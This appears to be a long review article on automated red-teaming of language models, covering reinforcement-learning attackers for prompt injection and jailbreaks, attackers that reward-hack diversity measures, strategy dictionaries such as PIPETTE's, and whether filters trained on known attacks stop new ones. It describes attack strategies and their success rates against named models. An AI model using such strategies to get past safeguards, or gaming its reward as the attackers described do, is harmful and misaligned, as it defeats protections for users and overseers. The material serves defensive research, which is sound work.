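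The percentages somewhat overstate the workers' success. Workers saw the software's output before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could discard failed attempts, while the random sample included every page. The study shows that people who search deliberately can find serious errors that random sampling misses, but it had no comparison group of searchers paid under a different scheme, so it doesn't show that scaling the reward to confidence made them better at finding those errors. The 2025 experiments are a stronger basis for judging a payment rule because they included a group paid for harm.

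Attenberg and colleagues did not pay for novelty either. The reward rose with the software's confidence, whether or not the page resembled earlier finds, so workers had only one quantity to maximise. A later project came closer to searching for uncatalogued failures. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that his team was building a system to detect misconduct in financial institutions. The data already included past cases, so the team asked independent financial analysts to think of kinds of misconduct nobody had yet caught. Unlike the Prolific participants, these analysts were experts comparing their ideas with a known record.

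Searchers can also get more direction than a score provides. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes software that derives simple rules approximating how a model reaches its confident decisions and shows them to workers one at a time. A worker might see that the model treats pages about cooking as harmless, and look for a hateful one. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, found that workers with this kind of guidance discovered confident errors more efficiently than the comparison methods did. A red-teaming organiser could similarly give each tester a different area and pay only for harm, but this would bring back the central direction that novelty pay was meant to avoid.

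## Automated attackers rewarded for new strategies

Developers can also train an AI model to attack other models, using a numerical reward based on success alone or on both success and novelty. The model can make tens of thousands of attempts in one training run, so it has many more chances than the Prolific participants had to find new failures, but also more chances to exploit a loophole in the reward.

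### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version for prompt injection, called RL-Hammer. The attacking model receives a goal, such as making an AI agent unlock its user's front door, and writes eight injections for it. A program inserts each injection into the text that the agent receives from a tool, then scores the injection 1 if the agent unlocks the door and 0 if it doesn't.

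Training then compares each injection with the others for the same goal:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight injections succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce text like the two successes and less likely to produce text like the six failures. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker gets no training signal from that goal.

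This is a problem against well-defended targets, where almost every early attempt fails. Wen and colleagues' basic method had almost no success against such models, even after long training. They solved this by training the attacker against an easy target and a hard one together, with partial credit for breaking only one. Some strategies the attacker found on the easy target also worked on the hard one, which gave it successes to learn from. The improved attacker succeeded on 98% of test cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

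### Rewarding success alone

If an attacker is rewarded only for success, a successful attack gets the same reward whether its strategy is repeated or new. Suppose an attacker against the online shop's assistant starts by using three strategies equally often. Falsely claiming to be the manager works 60% of the time, the story about a generous shopkeeper works 50% of the time, and asking in verse works 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume that each round of training multiplies each strategy's share of the attacks by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

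After one round, the false manager accounts for 50% of attacks, the story for 42% and requests in verse for 8%. The false manager's share rises to 86% after ten rounds, with the story making up almost all the rest, and to 97% after 20. The story still works half the time, but the attacker has almost stopped producing it. Requests in verse, which may expose a different weakness, fall below 1% within three rounds.

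This is mode collapse, and Wen and colleagues observed it in practice. Their attackers tended to settle on one pattern, in some cases a fixed opening and closing that worked with almost any goal placed between them. A tester could then discard the attacker and keep the template. Training again from a different random starting point could produce a different pattern, so a red team could get some variety by training several attackers. But it would have to pay for each training run, and two attackers might still settle on the same strategy.

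Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing during training. In three runs, an attacker and a defender took turns training, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. At regular intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured the distance between the embeddings of the eight attacks. By the end, the attacker's first attempt succeeded for 58% to 85% of requests, compared with at most 4% before training, while the distance between its attacks fell to 61% to 63% of its starting level.

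In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied before they narrowed, in one case by 66%. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end, while those that asked for the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%. Fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of the final successes in one run but only 32% in another.

Part of the measured narrowing may be due to length, because attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the remaining variety was 68% to 72% of the starting level. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which can make the effect look more certain than it is. No person checked the software's strategy labels.

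Attacks can narrow even when the defender keeps improving, although a defender that blocks whatever the attacker repeats might be expected to prevent this. OpenAI's GPT-Red relies on improving defenders to force new attacks. Tava's defender also kept training, but the attacks still narrowed. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delayed the narrowing, but the experimental groups had converged by the 24th iteration.

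Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) similarly found, in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, that reinforcement learning did not automatically make their attacker's attacks more diverse. Training raised its average success from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied.

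The NVIDIA attackers got much of their variety from their instructions. Another model had listed specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request, and each training prompt named one example and one disguise. Like assigning areas to human testers, this spreads attacks only across ideas already on a list.

### Rewarding different wording

Two methods from 2024 made variety part of the attacker's objective. Curiosity-driven red-teaming added a reward for novelty, and Rainbow Teaming kept a collection of different kinds of attack while searching for stronger examples of each. Later that year, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* described an attacker that makes several attempts in a row and gets a higher reward for attempts that differ from its earlier ones. Its prompt injections became almost as diverse as those a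 model wrote after seeing one example.

Rewarding variety requires measuring it, and many designs do this by comparing the text of attacks. Wen and colleagues tried four such measures as additional rewards. The table shows three of them: the word overlap between two attacks, the similarity of their embeddings, and their similarity as rated by an AI judge. Lower numbers mean more variety.

| Attacker's reward | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | AI judge's similarity | Attack success rate |
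|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Success and low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Success and low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Success and low similarity to the AI judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each attacker scored very well on the measure it was trained on, with almost no drop in its success rate. But when the researchers read the attacks, they often found that they used the same strategy. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap had changed capitalization and swapped words. The one rewarded for low embedding similarity had put unrelated trivia questions in front of the same injection. This is "reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

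The AI judge rated the similarity of the embedding-trained attacker's attacks at only 0.01, although the examples that Wen and colleagues print share the same core. In the shop, an attacker could collect a novelty reward each time by asking a different question about penguins and then claiming to be the manager.

Embeddings are vulnerable to this because they reflect a text's topic more than its strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that shared a harmful request, a strategy or both. In one test, pairs that shared both had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. Changing the request had more than five times the effect of changing the strategy in that test, and two to three times the effect in the other three. The nearest-neighbour score in the experiments with people had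 a similar weakness. *CoFiBreak* reduces the problem by removing the part of the embedding that identifies the request before measuring distances.

*PISmith* (2026) describes a method that rewards entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's choice of words is. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the paper splits this penalty into two parts:

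penalty = cross-entropy between attacker and original model − attacker's entropy

The penalty encourages unpredictable text, which makes rare attacks easier to find, but it also keeps the attacker close to a general-purpose model with little knowledge of attacks. PISmith therefore drops the part that keeps the attacker close to that model and rewards unpredictability (entropy) directly. RL-Hammer drops the whole penalty, because Wen and colleagues found that it limited the attacker's success.

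Like the other measures, entropy does not distinguish varied wording from varied strategy. Suppose an attack has ten places where either of two synonyms fits equally well. Choosing at random in each place gives 1,024 wordings of the same strategy and 10 bits of entropy. Choosing at random among three different strategies adds only 1.6 bits, so the bonus for the synonyms would be about six times as large.

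### Rewarding coverage of strategies

Another approach is to identify the strategy behind each attack and reward the attacker for choosing rarely used ones. Song and colleagues do this with a fixed list of strategies. An AI judge marks which ones appear in each turn of a conversation, and the conversation gets a higher reward if other attacks on the same request rarely use them. The attacker also gets a smaller reward for varied content, such as different characters or formats.

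Only attacks that reach a minimum level of effectiveness can earn either bonus. When the researchers lowered this minimum to zero, measured diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded fell from 67% to 41%. Rewarding diversity without requiring enough success can therefore produce varied attacks that do not work.

The method found between 1.6 and 2.0 times as many different strategies as its strongest competitor for the same number of successes. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers counted strategies using a separate, more detailed list of 397. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional settings, while Claude Opus 4.6 was most vulnerable to requests for step-by-step instructions, so an attacker that relies on only one strategy could make either model look safer than it is.

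But a fixed list cannot help much with uncatalogued strategies. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their list cannot incorporate new strategies as they emerge. An attack that fits none of its categories gets no strategy bonus, although it can still earn the reward for varied content.

### How PIPETTE builds a dictionary of strategies

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with one built from the attacker's own successes. It first trains an attacker to hijack an agent through indirect prompt injection while the agent stays unchanged, then uses the successful attacks to train the agent to resist.

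Whenever an attack succeeds, a small language model reads it and writes a record of each strategy it contains. Each record has a short name, the relevant words from the attack, and an explanation of how those words divert the agent from its task. The explanation leaves out details such as account numbers and email addresses because they would make two uses of the same strategy look different.

The records soon contain many descriptions of the same few ideas, so the next step is to compress them. Software turns every explanation into an embedding and looks for 32 basic strategies that can reproduce all the explanations in combination. It chooses them by minimising

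½ × (reconstruction error) + α × (total weight on the basic strategies)

The first term favours a dictionary that reproduces the explanations accurately, the second favours using few entries per explanation, and α sets the balance between them. A language model then names and describes each entry, and the software merges near-duplicates. One entry in the paper covers injections that falsely state that the agent has finished its current task, and another covers injections that present the attacker's goal as an ordinary to-do list item.

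To judge a new attack, the software picks out the five dictionary entries that best reproduce its explanation. A larger language model, the grader, then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries explain the way the attack works. It divides the strategy into components, counts the essential ones double, and lowers the rating if the dictionary misses any essential component. PIPETTE converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages it if the attack contains several strategies. The result is the Explainability Score (ES), which is close to 1 for a familiar attack and close to 0 for a new one. The reward for covering new strategies is

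strategy reward = success × (1 − ES)

where success is 1 or 0. Here are three attacks on the shop's assistant, when the dictionary already includes false claims of authority:

| Attack | Success | ES | Strategy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer claims to be the head of sales | 1 | 0.9 | 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 |
| A customer uses the story about a generous shopkeeper | 1 | 0.2 | 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 |
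| A customer asks in verse, and the assistant refuses | 0 | Any value | 0 |

The head-of-sales attack earns little even with original wording, and the verse earns nothing however original its idea is. Putting a penguin question before the false claim should not raise the reward either, because the question does not help divert the assistant. Combinations of known strategies also earn little, since the dictionary can explain each part. An attack that combined a fully explained strategy with an entirely new one would have an ES of 0.5 and earn half the maximum.

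The strategy reward adds to the ordinary reward for success and counts half as much, so familiar attacks that succeed are still rewarded. Its influence grows as the attacker improves, because PIPETTE compares each reward separately within a group of six attacks on the same task. Suppose all six succeed, five with an ES of 0.9 and a new one with an ES of 0.2. Their success rewards are identical and so have no effect on training, but the strategy reward still gives the new attack an advantage of 2.24 and each of the others −0.45.

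### Why the dictionary has to grow without forgetting

Suppose the first dictionary contains only the false manager, and the attacker then discovers the shopkeeper story. If the dictionary never changed, the story would earn 0.8 every time. The attacker could repeat it for the rest of training, collapsing onto the shopkeeper story instead of the false manager.

Rebuilding the dictionary from the latest attacks alone would create a different loophole. The story would soon enter the dictionary and stop earning much, but the false manager would drop out because the attacker had stopped using it. The attacker could then return to the false manager for a high reward, and keep switching between the two after each rebuild indefinitely, without finding a third strategy.

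PIPETTE rebuilds its dictionary every 25 training steps from all the records it has kept and the records from new attacks with an ES below 0.5. The false manager and the story then stay in the dictionary, and only a different strategy can earn a high strategy reward. The limit of 0.5 also prevents thousands of repeats from dominating the calculation and crowding out rarer strategies.

Some loopholes remain. A new strategy keeps its high reward until the next rebuild, and the attacker makes 1,800 attempts between rebuilds (25 steps × 12 tasks × 6 attacks). In a much longer run, 32 entries might be too few to keep every strategy separate. The attacker might also learn to write text that makes the grader describe an old strategy as new, much as trivia questions misled the AI judge that Wen and colleagues used.

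### Evidence that breaking more tasks does not produce better defences

Before testing their own attacker, He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer and PISmith as sources of training data. They ran both against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 task pairs, each combining a user's request with an attacker's goal. They then trained defenders on the successful attacks in two ways. One used reinforcement learning and rewarded the defender for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The other trained the defender to imitate the actions the original model took when there was no attack.

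The researchers tested each defender on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that it had not trained on. One was static, and the other two were adaptive searches of up to about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, so a lower number means a stronger defender. The two rows on training tasks show the share of the 560 pairs that each attacker broke at least once.

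| Measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: training tasks broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Qwen3-4B: defender broken after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B: defender broken after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: training tasks broken | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: defender broken after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
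| Llama-3.1-8B: defender broken after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke about twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer and supplied 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 4,282. But after reinforcement learning, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 47.5% of the test pairs, compared with 27.5% for the defender trained on RL-Hammer's. The defender apparently learned nothing useful from PISmith's additional attacks, as one would expect if most of them repeated the same few strategies.

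However, the comparison used only 40 test pairs, so those percentages represent 19 and 11 failures. If the two sets of results were independent, a gap of at least eight would arise by chance about one time in ten. In the other three comparisons between RL-Hammer and PISmith, the gap was only one or two pairs, and in one of them PISmith produced the better defender. The results are good evidence that breaking more training tasks does not guarantee a stronger defence, but weak evidence that it makes a defence worse.

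The evidence for PIPETTE's attacker is more consistent, because its data produced the strongest defender in all four comparisons. The attacker also broke the most training tasks and collected the most attacks, so the variety of its strategies may not be the only reason its data worked better. PISmith's results suggest that quantity alone is not enough, but the methods also differed in how many attacks they made on each task. He et al. do not claim that poor coverage of strategies fully explains the differences between defenders.

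### When the attackers stopped finding new strategies

He and colleagues also tracked how much each attacker added to the range of known strategies during training. Every 25 steps, they built a dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and measured how well it explained a set of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. If an attacker keeps finding strategies that other attacks also use, this score should keep rising.

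RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving or fell after the first two measurements. PIPETTE's attacker later reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models. RL-Hammer and PISmith kept breaking tasks, but their later successes did little to help explain the unseen attacks.

He et al. blame rewards that measure wording rather than strategy. This explanation fits PISmith, which rewards entropy but reduces that bonus once the attacker's average success passes a threshold, so an attacker that has found one working strategy has less incentive to look for another. It fits RL-Hammer less well, because Wen et al. tested rewards for varied wording in a separate experiment. Their main recipe rewards only success, which may explain its early plateau instead.

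The test may also favour PIPETTE, because it uses the same kind of score that PIPETTE's attacker trained on. Nobody has checked the grader's ratings against human judgements. If the grader is wrong about what makes two strategies different, PIPETTE's attacker would learn to produce strategies that fit those errors, and would then do well on a test with the same errors. All the unseen attacks in this test were also of one type, which imitates the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. A dictionary that explains these well could still miss other kinds of attack. The strength of the defenders is better evidence, because the benchmark's own software decided whether an attack had succeeded.

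### The complete system and its limits

The full version of PIPETTE adds a new method for training the defender. Before acting, the agent checks whether the latest text it read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, it also gets credit for individual words that are more likely when it ignores an injection than when it obeys one. The aim is to reduce needless refusals.

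The researchers tested the complete system on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The stronger of the two adaptive searches broke the original Qwen3.6-27B on 70% of the 40 test pairs and the PIPETTE version on 5%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. Both models completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. These improvements reflect both stages together, so they do not show how much the strategy reward contributed.

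He and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by choosing 40 pairs on which static attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. But the model that wrote the adaptive attacks had only four billion parameters. A stronger attacker, or one with more than about 250 attempts, might break the defenders more often. The comparison of training data used even smaller defenders, of four and eight billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the same reward would improve a leading commercial model.

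PIPETTE also trains its attacker only once, against the original agent. The attacker never attacks the improved agent, so it cannot find weaknesses that the agent's new training introduces. Repeating the process may be difficult, because an attacker that rarely succeeds against the improved agent has little to learn from.

Adding a reward for variety can also disrupt training. In one experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded attacks for low embedding similarity to a set of earlier attacks, which produced more varied attacks and more successes on unfamiliar goals. When they added the same reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker became very weak. They ran each version only once. They also gave variety the same weight as success, and a smaller weight might have avoided the problem. PIPETTE gives its strategy reward half the weight of success,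 but He and colleagues do not report results for other weights.

### Recording why an attack works

PIPETTE describes strategies in its dictionary but does not test whether the descriptions are correct. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. It uses a group of AI agents that work like researchers, instead of training an attacker with rewards. One agent first proposes why a target should fail, under what condition, and what evidence would disprove the idea. Another agent then writes an attack to test it. Stating the explanation first stops the system from inventing a reason after an attack happens to succeed.

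One of the resulting explanations concerns a coding agent that accepts a series of harmless-looking edits which together remove a security check. The new system records the idea that individually harmless changes can combine to disable a safeguard, rather than the edits themselves, as a database of attack texts would. Testers can then apply the idea to a different project. If the attack fails there, either the necessary condition is absent or the explanation is wrong.

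The system accepts an explanation after at least three tests have confirmed it, at least one attack based on it has succeeded, and

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in three tests give 0.8, which is enough, but three in five give only 0.57. The researchers ended up with 117 explanations in eight families. Some recurred across agents, while others appeared only in particular settings.

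Attacks based on these explanations succeeded on an average of 47.0% of new tasks, with one attempt per task and no feedback, compared with 32.8% for the strongest competing method. Some of the gap may come from the choice of models, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 searched for the explanations, while Qwen 3.7 Max generated the attacks the other methods learned from. On one of the three benchmarks, replaying the published attacks did slightly better than using the explanations.

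As with PISmith, success during the search was a poor guide to the value of what it found. Every ten rounds, another agent reviewed the collection for gaps, weak hypotheses and signs of reward hacking. Removing this agent lowered success during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 percentage points.

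## Whether defences trained on known attacks stop new ones

He and colleagues found that the attacker with the widest range of strategies also produced the strongest defenders. Most developers, however, have to start from attacks already on record. The value of a longer record depends on whether a defence learns what harmful requests have in common or only learns to recognise the recorded attacks.

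### When the catalogue is also the test

Some defences now draw on catalogues automatically. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for public jailbreak datasets, selects popular ones and adds them to its store of examples. It also searches the titles and abstracts of new research papers for attacks, so a newly published attack can enter the defence without anyone deciding to add it.

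People who test defences often use the same public material as those who train them. *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises the common practice of testing a new defence on a fixed set of published attacks that worked against an earlier model. If the defence was trained on those attacks, a high score may show only that it recognises them.

Removing duplicates does not solve the problem. Suppose the online shop's owner has 500 recorded attacks that use 12 strategies, about 40 attacks for each. The owner trains a filter on 400 of them, chosen at random, and tests it on the other 100. No message appears in both groups, but almost certainly every strategy does, so the test measures only how well the filter handles new wording. To test it on new strategies, the owner would have to train it on attacks that use 11 of the strategies, test it on attacks that use the twelfth, and repeat this with each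 strategy left out in turn. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which ordinary splits inflated a standard measure of detection by up to 8.4 points, compared with leaving out whole datasets.

Commercial models also seem to have learned to recognise famous attacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 harmful requests to six models, both plainly and inside well-known "persona" jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules. With five attempts per request, each of the three personas worked for at least 95% of requests on Vicuna, an older open model. On GPT-4o, none of the personas worked for any request, although 7% of the plain requests did. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5% of the plain requests and at most 1% of those with a persona.

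Luo and Han think the likely reason is safety training against fixed personas. These models apparently treat the persona itself as a warning sign, which protects them only while attackers use it. When they disguised the same requests differently and allowed 36 attempts, Luo and Han succeeded with 98% of the requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests with the same number of attempts succeeded 8% and 6% of the time, respectively.

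### New versions of recorded strategies

Catalogues are most useful when the next attack is a variation on a recorded one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way of defending models that relies on this. The developer watches for new jailbreaks and tries to block each whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a defence that stops everything.

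To produce more training examples, a language model reads a recorded jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes imitations that apply it to other harmful requests. The developer then trains an input filter on the imitations, along with harmless messages so that the filter doesn't learn to block everything. Peng and colleagues tested this on six strategies, with 1,000 attempted imitations of each. After the filter had trained on one successful example per strategy and its imitations, the success rate of further attacks using those strategies fell by 99.6% on average.

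Peng and colleagues also tested variants that the filter had not seen, such as a different cipher, or a gradual conversation with the messages in code. Attack success fell by 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. They call these variants "out-of-distribution", but each is a recorded strategy that has been altered or combined with an extra trick. The result therefore covers new wording and some new combinations, but gives little evidence about new strategies. Text-matching rules written by a language model worked well on the familiar versions but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the trained filter did.

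Much of the gain came from the imitations. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. If software can turn one example into hundreds, a developer offering a bounty gains little by paying testers for further wordings and much more by paying for the first example of a strategy.

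Later systems have made the updates more automatic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects inputs unlike its training data and learns from them. In most tests with successive waves of unfamiliar jailbreaks, it reached its best performance faster than the other filters. It took 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. Attacks based on a fixed template took two updates, and more complex ones took longer. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small filter in commercial use through six rounds of updates, which dealt with three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the filter had not covered. The paper also notes that the usual benchmarks do not expand as new jailbreaks appear, so a filter can keep a good score while failing against newer threats.

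Rapid patching can't undo the harm an attack does before anyone notices it. Peng and colleagues expect rapid patching to work best when each failure does little damage, because the developer then has time to fix it. If a single answer could contribute directly to a catastrophe, a patch the next day would be too late. The method also assumes the developer can tell afterwards which conversations contained a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues suggest bounties as one way to hear about new jailbreaks sooner. They think early warning works best if most of the people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use strategies similar to those of malicious attackers.

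### Strategies left out of training

A few studies have removed whole families of attack from the training data and tested on those. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this with four published families of attacks that try to make a model reveal its standing instructions. The researchers trained a detector on three families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been left out. The detector caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. But all these attacks have the same aim, so a detector can succeed by recognising the aim, whatever strategy the attacker uses.

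Jailbreaks have many different aims, but a similar approach may still work for them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts a few of a model's internal components. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised this to only 96.58%. Its over-refusal rate, a measure of needless refusals, was about 10% in both cases.

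Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, taught models how attackers disguise requests. They broke down 13 known jailbreak techniques into 21 basic operations, such as replacing words or translating them. They then trained small models to look for these operations in a prompt, work out the hidden request and respond safely. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a bonus for identifying operations not on the list.

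The researchers tested the trained models against four attacks, which they date to 2025, that used operations outside the list. On one benchmark, these attacks succeeded on 88% to 94% of requests against an undefended seven-billion-parameter model. Against the trained version, the success rate was 2% to 6%, and it stayed below 10% on the two other models and the second benchmark.

This is encouraging, but the four attacks may not have been very hard to stop. SafeDecoding, an earlier defence that Pu and colleagues used for comparison, held their success rates to between 8% and 11% on the same model and benchmark. Nobody adapted the attacks to the new defence, either. Pu and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the bonus for unlisted operations, since the attacks still succeeded 8% to 22% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the results they give for the complete method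 in that comparison match those they report elsewhere for a different model. The bonus still appears to help when the right model's results are used, though slightly less.

Protection carried over best between similar attacks. Training on two techniques that hide a request in a scenario or in computer code protected especially well against unfamiliar attacks, including one that hides the request in a function call. Other pairs of techniques gave less protection. One would expect this if a defence mainly extends to strategies that exploit the same underlying weakness, as the false manager and the generous shopkeeper do in the shop.

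One direct test would be to train a defence only on pretences and then attack it only in unfamiliar languages. *AttentionSwitch* comes closest, because one version was trained on no jailbreaks. But its test included well-known types of jailbreak, which the developers of the underlying models may already have trained against. So there is very little evidence on whether defences stop attacks that exploit a new weakness, the most original kind that a bounty could buy.

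### A filter that fell from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a much worse result. Young tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter from Alibaba, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young thinks the filter may have overfitted to public benchmarks, perhaps because its training data contained them, but says the study cannot prove this.

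The two sets are not directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, while all but ten of the new prompts were harmful. A filter that blocked nothing would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 31 points unrelated to memorisation.

Young does not report separate results for the harmful prompts in each set, so the last two columns below give rough estimates based on the study's other totals. The estimates are ranges because Young does not say how each filter classified the ten harmless new prompts.

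| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Among harmful prompts alone, the fall remains for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, but LlamaGuard's 26-point drop almost disappears because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Young identifies Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the filter that generalised best. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard did, but only about half of them, and it misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts in the study.

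The new prompts were also subtler. Many of the public ones ask openly for something harmful, such as malicious software, whereas the new ones often place the request in a believable professional setting. In one of Young's examples, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks about the process for getting access to a database. An honest employee might ask the same question, so letting it through a filter is not clearly a mistake. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

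The ideas behind these prompts were not especially new either. The ten filters did worst on requests with a corporate pretext, misclassifying them 96.8% of the time overall, yet claiming a false role is one of the most familiar strategies on record. A fairer test would be to reword the public prompts, keeping them equally blatant, and check whether the scores still fell. Young's results are good evidence that a high score on public prompts does not predict how a filter will handle subtle ones, but weaker evidence that the filters had memorised the public prompts.

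### A perfect score and a zero

Neves and colleagues report an even larger drop. A detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 score of 1.000 on a set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Neves and colleagues treat the contrast as evidence of memorisation because the 50 prompts overlapped with public data.

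But the two sets test different tasks. The first contains prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The second contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all made plainly with no attempt to trick the model, so a detector that has learned to spot injections and jailbreaks has nothing to find there. Similarly, the shop owner's detector could catch every false manager and still miss a customer who openly asked for help with a burglary.

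The zero is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues state that they used the best alarm threshold for each detector, but a detector that flagged all 200 prompts would score 0.67, so 0.000 cannot be the best result. It more likely comes from a fixed threshold. On a measure that does not depend on the threshold, protectai-v2 scored 0.600, meaning it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is poor but not a complete failure, and it doesn't show what the detector had memorised.

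While building their own detector, GuardNet, Neves and colleagues removed training datasets whose licences were too restrictive, and the detector's score fell by about 0.16. Training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. The removed datasets evidently contained kinds of attack that the others lacked. A public catalogue may therefore be much less useful for defence if its licence prevents companies from training on it.

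### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* is stronger evidence of failure, because it tested each defence on the task it was designed for. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original reports. They used adaptive attacks against every defence, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work. Some attacks were automated, using reinforcement learning or other ways of searching for better prompts. Others came from the contest that paid for the shortest injections and had more than 500 participants.

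| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% success against PIGuard, over 90% against the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% success against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

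Defences trained on known attacks did no better than the others. On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

The attackers did not need new strategies to achieve this. Most of the successful attacks on the trained models posed as instructions from the system's operator, which is a familiar trick. The same types of attack worked on models defended with extra instructions as on undefended models. The defences therefore failed against new versions of old ideas once the attacker could see which attempts failed, a weakness that a static test can't reveal.

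One objection is that real attackers rarely have such good conditions. The researchers deliberately assumed plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their search used each filter's confidence score as feedback. A company might ban a real user after a few dozen suspicious messages. The study shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not what resources that would take. Training on known attacks may still stop people who copy a prompt from the internet, and *The Attacker Moves Second* itself says that filters can block unsophisticated attacks.

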